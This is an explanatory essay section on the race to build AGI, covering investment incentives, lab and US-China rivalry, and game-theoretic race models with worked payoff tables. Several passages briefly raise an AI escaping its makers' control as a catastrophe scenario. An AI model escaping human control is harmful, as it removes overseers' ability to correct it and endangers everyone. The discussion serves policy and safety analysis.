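The AI Now Institute argues that companies keep promising AGI because the promise attracts investment. If AGI is always a few months or years away, investors have a reason to pay for ever more chips, and governments have a reason to help. The institute believes warnings of extinction have the same effect, because they make AI seem immensely powerful. It compares the boom to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on military and general AI and failed to meet its goals.

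The institute cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That evidence is much less convincing now that OpenAI's Astra has come close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and customers are paying Anthropic $17 billion a quarter for what its models can already do. But current sales don't justify commitments worth 13 years of revenue, so the investors who finance them are still betting on much more capable AI.

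The main reply to the commercial case is that many founders believed in AGI before there was money in it. Legg suggested the term in 2002, eight years before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI announced its goal in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, and concluded only later that it needed billions of dollars. In notes from a private call in September 2017, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that OpenAI's mission should be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. Musk, the largest donor, was on that call, so it had some fundraising purpose, but he was already worried about AGI and hardly needed persuading that it mattered.

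Sincere beliefs can serve as marketing. Suppose ten founders honestly disagree about when AGI will arrive, and investors give the most money to the two who expect it soonest. Those two will run the largest labs and give the most interviews, so the public will mostly hear forecasts that AGI is near, even though nobody has lied. Investors don't have to believe the forecasts themselves if they expect to sell their shares to someone who does.

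## The case from rivals: someone worse will build it first

Some of the people who fear AGI most have founded companies to build it. They expect somebody to build it regardless, and they would rather it were somebody careful. Governments reason in much the same way about other countries. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it.
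3. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. Our joining the race would do more good than the added competition would do harm.

The conclusion, that we should build AGI ourselves, needs all four.

### Labs founded as safeguards

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. By November, he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity.

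The founders were mainly worried about Google's DeepMind. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

Before it had published any research, OpenAI was competing with DeepMind. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so the lab wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months.

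The founders soon distrusted one another too. In September 2017, in an email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the company structure Musk wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. Sutskever pointed out that Musk feared the same thing from Hassabis.

Anthropic's founders reasoned the same way when they left OpenAI in 2021. The company calls its approach a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to lead. Musk gave a similar reason for starting xAI in 2023. That April, a month after signing the open letter for a moratorium, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google, an AI that seeks the truth and would therefore be unlikely to wipe out humans.

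In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried that Google had too much of the talent. By 2023, Google had three challengers whose founders had all talked about safety, and all three needed researchers, chips and customers to keep up. Google sped up as well. In a RAND Corporation report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. He might have done so without OpenAI, but he would have had less reason to.

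In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but still believed Anthropic was trying its best.

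A new lab can be more careful than its rivals and still make the world less safe. Suppose each existing lab would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built AGI first, and a careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry, adding three points to each lab's risk, the overall risk rises by half a point. A founder can't easily estimate how much risk the added competition creates, and has an incentive to underestimate it. The newcomer might also reduce the risk by improving its rivals' behaviour through its research or example.

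### From rival labs to rival countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, so he wanted the United States to build it first.

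Aschenbrenner also thought a US lead would make AI safer. The United States could use part of its lead to spend extra time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

American officials have since adopted the part of this argument about building AGI first. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for restraint, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

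President Trump said in the same month that the United States was leading China and everyone else. If so, by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, it could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Under Bessent's version of the argument, it could not, because any pause would let China win, however large the US lead.

### Is China racing?

Bessent's claim depends on what China would do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race could end in defeat by a rival, a war, or the loss of human control over AI. They doubt that China has joined one, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race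 "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Some of those who make this argument benefit from it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and technology companies do much of the lobbying on the subject. The US government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may prioritize spreading AI through its economy over building the most advanced models.

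This evidence mostly concerns the Chinese government, and a secret programme wouldn't show up in public statements. Chinese companies are competing, though, and Alibaba has said it is aiming for superintelligence. These companies could overtake American labs that had stopped, even without orders from Beijing. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that the United States must race, but it doesn't show that China would match an American pause.

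American talk of a race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing. Predictions like Bessent's would then be partly self-fulfilling.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the technology's future, argues that people routinely slow down valuable technologies, often out of caution. Her argument challenges Altman's view that nobody could stop AI and Bessent's view that nobody can pause it. Even minor obstacles can delay a technology for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Marc Andreessen's complaint about nuclear power also supports her case, because he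 objects that caution held the technology back.

Grace adds that slowing AI doesn't require a single global treaty. Governments with similar fears could pass similar rules separately, and researchers could come to see some kinds of work as disreputable.

Penicillin didn't give any country power over another, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AGI. Several countries raced to build them, but most countries never built them, partly because of an agreement not to. Whether two rivals hold back depends on what each would gain by going ahead anyway, which the RAND report tries to work out.

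In its model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x of winning, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

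(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. The left side is then 12, and the average payoffs to one country are:

| Cost of acceleration (c) | Both careful | It alone accelerates | Rival alone accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When the cost is 5, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what its rival does, and both end up with 65 instead of 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 20, neither country gains by being the first to accelerate, so careful development by both is stable. This is a coordination game, and the countries' main problem is trusting each other.

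In both rows, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, which is Bessent's reasoning. But the model assumes that one hurried project does all the harm and a second adds none. If the second added more than 12, a country with a racing rival would do better to stay careful. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results. They also assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so their model can't be used to test whether both could refrain.

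They then let the game run for many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unpredictable time. Even when the prize for winning outweighs the drawbacks of haste, countries may stay careful if careful development benefits them more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. An agreement to develop AGI carefully is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could also create conditions for cooperation.

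### How much danger makes a pause worthwhile

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, allows both sides to stop. If W is the value of winning, D is the harm of a catastrophe (both measured from a world where nobody builds superintelligence) and q is the chance that building it ends in catastrophe, a mutual pause is stable when

q > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, about the risk that Musk and Amodei have given publicly. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side.

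The worse it would be to lose to a rival, the more trust a pause requires. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and both sides are equally likely to win if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. Fear of an authoritarian victory is therefore a reason to demand better proof that the other side has stopped, but it doesn't make a pause irrational.

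### Who would control it?

The second and third premises assume that AGI would obey whoever built it. Keep the Future Human disputes this. It argues that companies see themselves as responsible stewards and states as necessary guardians, but that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. If a system escaped its makers' control, their good intentions would matter much less, and mainly through how hard those intentions had made them try to prevent the escape.

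In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so building looks safer. But the government has assumed that its own restraint can't change what China does. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, waiting would be safer, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

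In the example, defeat is also as bad as human extinction, but not everyone would rank them equally. When discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

Hawks make a serious argument that an authoritarian ruler with an obedient superintelligence might be impossible to remove. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders, but this ruler might not need them. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States remained a liberal democracy.

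They doubt that it would. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of a superintelligence would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the country gained over its rivals. A hawk can answer that elections and courts make abuse less likely. That is a fair point when comparing the two countries, but a secret crash programme would leave voters and judges little time or information with which to act.

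### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead that the United States can keep long enough to spend. Katzke and Futerman argue that his assumptions make this unlikely. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm everyone else, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival, and they might attack its data centres before it was finished. They would have no reason to do so in three cases:

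- They don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- They don't know how close the project is. Hiding that would be very hard, because such a project needs enormous amounts of power, many chips and a large staff.
- They think they might win themselves. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare months for safety work.

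Spies could wipe out the leading project's advantage by stealing its model weights. Tighter security would reduce that danger, but a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack the project. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites would also make it easier to destroy.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, which is also when Aschenbrenner wanted to stop and use up the lead.

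### Could either side check?

Hawks also doubt that anyone could enforce a pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks that compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that there is "no pause button". In his view, a country that discovered cheating too late couldn't retaliate as it could after a nuclear attack, because it would already have lost.

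Katzke and Futerman reply that whatever makes a superintelligence project hard to hide also makes it possible to inspect. They add that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which an agreement would require. This last claim may be true of a military programme in the desert, but it is much less true of the leading labs, which can train new models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

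Inspection may also work only temporarily. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that covered the largest data centres could still allow some years for safety research, even if it couldn't last forever.

The US and Chinese governments have started to exchange some information. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that Bessent expected the two sides to share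 methods for testing advanced models before release. After a summit in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The alert channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, so neither can use it to find out whether the other has slowed down.

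## What models of a race predict about safety

Researchers study how competition affects safety by modeling a simple race. They specify what each competitor would gain by winning, what it would lose in a catastrophe, and how much caution would slow it down. Then they work out which choice would serve each competitor best.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs are equally close to AGI, and the first to finish will earn $100 billion. Each can test its system for six months or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it wins 90% of the time. A tested system is safe, but an untested one has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys both companies. One lab's average payoffs, in billions of dollars, are:

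| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 50 | 10 |
| Lab skips the tests | 72 | 40 |

The lab earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both skip the tests and each gets 40 instead of the 50 it would get if both ran them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two countries in the RAND report.

If an untested system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20%, the payoffs become:

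| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 50 | 10 |
| Lab skips the tests | 45 | 25 |

Now it is stable for both labs to test, because a lab that skipped the tests while its rival tested would get 45 instead of 50. It is also stable for both to skip the tests, because a lab that tested alone would get 10 instead of 25. A lab should test only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will.

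A smaller head start can have the same effect as a greater danger. If the risk stayed at 20% but the only lab to skip the tests had just a 60% chance of winning, it would earn 48, which is again less than 50.

Both tables treat the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma and argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. A lab that expected its rival to copy it would compare 40 with 50 in the first table and choose to test.

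### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of this kind with letters instead of numbers. All three worked with OpenAI at the time. They describe safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. In the example with a 50% risk, improving any of the last four by $10 billion lowers the trust that a lab needs:

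| Condition | What changes in the example | How sure the lab must be that its rival will test |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The lab becomes more confident in its rival | 75%, but the lab is more likely to reach it |
| Shared upside | If both test, each gets 60 instead of 50 | 50% |
| Low exposure | A lab that tests alone gets 20 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Low advantage | A lab that skips the tests alone gets 35 instead of 45 | 50% |
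| Shared downside | If both skip the tests, each gets 15 instead of 25 | 50% |

Customers, courts and regulators can change these payoffs. A fine for skipping tests reduces the advantage of doing so, and customers who pay more for tested systems increase the shared upside. Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't all race to the bottom. They expect the pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, accidents may hurt people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

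Companies can also police one another. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, one in nuclear power and one in chemicals. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

Real labs make many decisions over several years, so they can build trust and retaliate against rivals that cheat. A payoff table in which each lab chooses only once may therefore be too pessimistic. But if AI improves very suddenly, the labs may have no later chance to retaliate. A lab may also neglect safety without meaning to, or be unable to tell whether its rival has kept a promise.

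### Skill, enmity and information

Labs don't only choose between full testing and none, since they can also cut a week here and there. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety. Their race has four rules:

- Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
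- The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

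Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally safe rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

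s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is larger than 1.

More teams mean less safety, because a team that is less likely to win is less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to be careless enough to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up could draw level by choosing s − Δ, which would be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up gives up when these are equal, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. In a close race Δ is small, so the leader chooses a low level of safety.

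For µ = 2, the chance of a disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If skill matters a great deal, this effect can outweigh the extra competition. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

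Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They are more hesitant about using secrecy to reduce risk, since it can also keep teams from trusting each other enough to reach an agreement.

### Splitting an industry into more labs

Armstrong and colleagues added teams to their model without specifying where the teams' resources came from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm can spend its share on speed, which improves its chance of being first, or on safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms split the same pool, together they spend more of it on speed, so AGI becomes more dangerous.

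When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing, even though each expects that achieving AGI would hurt it more than help it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

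The critical number also matters for policies that restrict chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the danger, so restricting chips could backfire. When there are many firms, extra resources increase the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a public project that puts safety before speed, help in some cases. But mergers would concentrate power over AI, which worries both accelerationists and many of their critics.

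The model could explain why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A company can be careful without falling behind if a rule also slows its rivals. One company's convincing promise to slow down can also help, because its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too.

### When a shared catastrophe fails to deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025, revised May 2026) argues that competitors might keep racing even if the possible disaster were severe, because holding back wouldn't protect them from a rival's mistake.

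Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the average payoffs are:

- deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

A competitor suffers the same loss, D, from the catastrophe whether or not it deploys, so D cancels out of the comparison. The competitor does better by deploying whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

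Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 1,000. Deploying is worth −130 and letting the rival deploy is worth −200, so deploying is better by 70. If D doubles to 2,000, the payoffs fall to −330 and −400, and deploying is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of V in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and doubling D raises the upper end to 512.5.

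A competitor that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it expects the rival's AGI to be safe only 70% of the time, letting the rival deploy is worth −300, and deploying first is better by 170, an advantage that grows with D. By this reasoning, the founders who most fear AGI and least trust their rivals have the strongest reason to race.

But Tan's result depends on the rival deploying immediately. Suppose instead that the rival would wait another year if one lab held back, and that safety research in that year would raise π to 90%. Holding back would then be worth −100, which is better than −130. The size of the catastrophe would also matter again, because a larger D would make the extra year more valuable.

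Tan replies that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. This assumption may be realistic in the final weeks of a very close race, but it is less so years earlier, when a lab's decision to wait can still affect when its rival deploys and how safe the rival's system is.

Tan proposes two ways to shrink the suicide region. A company could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the company that deploys would lose its deposit, so the cost wouldn't cancel out. Removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of 2D, which no company could afford if D meant global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still shrink the region. Competitors could also agree to share the winnings. In the example with D = 1,000, the loser would need to receive about 49% of the value of AGI.

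Tan argues that inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but might cause a last-minute sprint if one side saw that the other was about to finish. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

### When rivals slow down without a rule

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result, because the leader in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. AI is harmless below the threshold, but once the leader's AI rises above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

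A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves. The result depends on the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which racing from the safety threshold would lead to disaster:

| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race |
| Between the two limits | The firms may race, or both may keep pace with safety |
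| Above (1 − g)α | Constant racing is unstable, and the firms can keep pace with safety |

If α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at 90% of full speed. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger, partly because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with safety.

Between the limits, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to make it race. The leader also keeps racing if AI is already far above the threshold, because a pause would have to last a long time and existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

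Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Suppose a firm races for six months before its rival can see the result, while safety advances at half of full speed. The firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race. In the middle range of danger, the firms may therefore be able to hold back only if they learn about each other's progress quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to track models before release.

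In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. Those teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how much risk they must take to win, but not to punish a team that cheats. Frontier labs release new models several times a year and can change course between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether labs should disclose their progress.

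In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate however much firms spend on it. The model can therefore show how competition affects a firm's willingness to wait, but not how it affects the firm's spending on safety staff or compute.

### A race among three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three labs. The race covers the "takeoff period" in Gan's earlier scenario, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

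Each lab goes faster than the three would choose together, for two reasons:

- **The hazard externality.** A catastrophe would destroy what all three labs have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss. It ignores two thirds of the expected cost its speed imposes on the industry.
- **The contest for the prize.** A lab that gets ahead is more likely to become the commercial leader. A one-month lead improves its odds against a rival by about 8%, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because one lab's better odds are another's worse odds.

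Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The danger here is the cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The required reductions are:

- for a racing lab: Nr + κ(N − 1)π
- for all the labs together under a common rule: r

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the strength of the contest (0.075), and π is now the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (one half). A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it cuts H by at least about 0.083, while the labs together would accept a cut of 0.0025. A month's delay that cut H by 0.02 would be worthwhile for the industry, but each lab would refuse it.

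The common rule sets the same share of compute for capability research at every lab, at the level that maximises the labs' joint payoff. Gan's main results are:

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
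| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule would stop nearly all capability research at first. The labs would still finish in 69 months because their compute doubles every six months. By then they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would exceed their starting total. A rule that delayed AGI by no more than a year, which governments might find easier to accept, would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

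Both the contest and the hazard externality are needed to explain such a fast race. Removing only the contest cuts the labs' research share to 0.33%, and removing only the hazard externality cuts it to 3.1%. Averaging over the two orders of removal, Gan attributes to the contest 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule.

### Restraint, openness and audits

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if the rule bound everyone. This is broadly consistent with the claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that caution can spread, but it suggests the effect may be modest. In Gan's model, rivals can even speed up slightly in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what else they have at stake.

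An 18-point fall would still benefit everyone else enormously, but the restrained lab's payoff doesn't include that benefit because the labs in this model care only about their own stakes. A founder who cared about other people's lives might choose restraint even though it almost guaranteed losing the prize.

Publishing research could slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and competition between them would end. Each lab's research would also bring everyone closer to AGI at the same rate as it increased the shared danger, so each lab would make the same trade-off as the whole industry.

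Gan calls this open source "in its ideal form". Real releases come late and leave out private research, and foreign rivals can use them too. Releasing a finished model's weights wouldn't be enough, because the developer would still know more than its rivals about how to build the next one. Gan also treats catastrophe as an AI escaping control, so the race model leaves out the danger that criminals would use the published findings.

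In the model, audits reduce the danger without slowing the race. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs would also raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

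Labs similarly offset some of the benefit when safety research becomes more productive. If it produced knowledge 25% faster, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their original speed, but only to 66% because they would speed up. Audits that raised safety spending that far would still reduce the risk slightly more than if one lab almost completely stopped its capability research.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

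Gan assumed a fast race and worked out how strong the contest must be to explain it, rather than measuring that strength. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. Gan then set κ to the value that would make self-interested labs choose that share.

Gan's method would attribute a lab's speed to the prize, so any other cause of haste would look like a stronger contest. The lab's leaders might hurry because they think delay causes deaths, or because they think the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead of 75%.

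The contest's share of the explanation depends heavily on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so a comparable figure would probably be higher. But labs that believed the full-speed risk was 5% to 10% would race in this model even without a prize for being first.

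The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so rushing reduces exposure more, and a lab does better by going almost as fast or almost as slowly as it can than by choosing 50%. Labs can still race in a short takeoff. If κ keeps its original value, labs facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into capability research and finish in seven months.

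Gan's case for delay also depends on safety research progressing during the extra time. The same scenario includes a judgement that stricter regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down. Accelerationists who doubt that waiting makes AI safer would therefore reject the 69-month result.

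The model fixes each lab's safety share, so it can't show whether competition makes labs cut it. It also leaves customers' payments out of a lab's payoff. As a result, a lab that could choose its safety share would move all the compute that serves customers into safety research, which a company with bills to pay couldn't do.

### Assumptions the models share

All of these models assume that developers benefit from being ahead, that caution slows them down, and that each developer does what it expects will best serve its own interests. None of the models estimates these effects from the behaviour of real labs.

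Being ahead may be less of an advantage than the models assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, labs have less reason to cut back on safety. They also point out that the race may have no finish line, in which case a lab that falls behind can try to catch up later.

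Caution may also slow a lab down less than the models assume, because even in a fierce race a lab might do safety work that also helps sales. The trade-off between safety and speed is clearer for work that customers don't notice, such as spending an extra month looking for rare dangerous behaviour.

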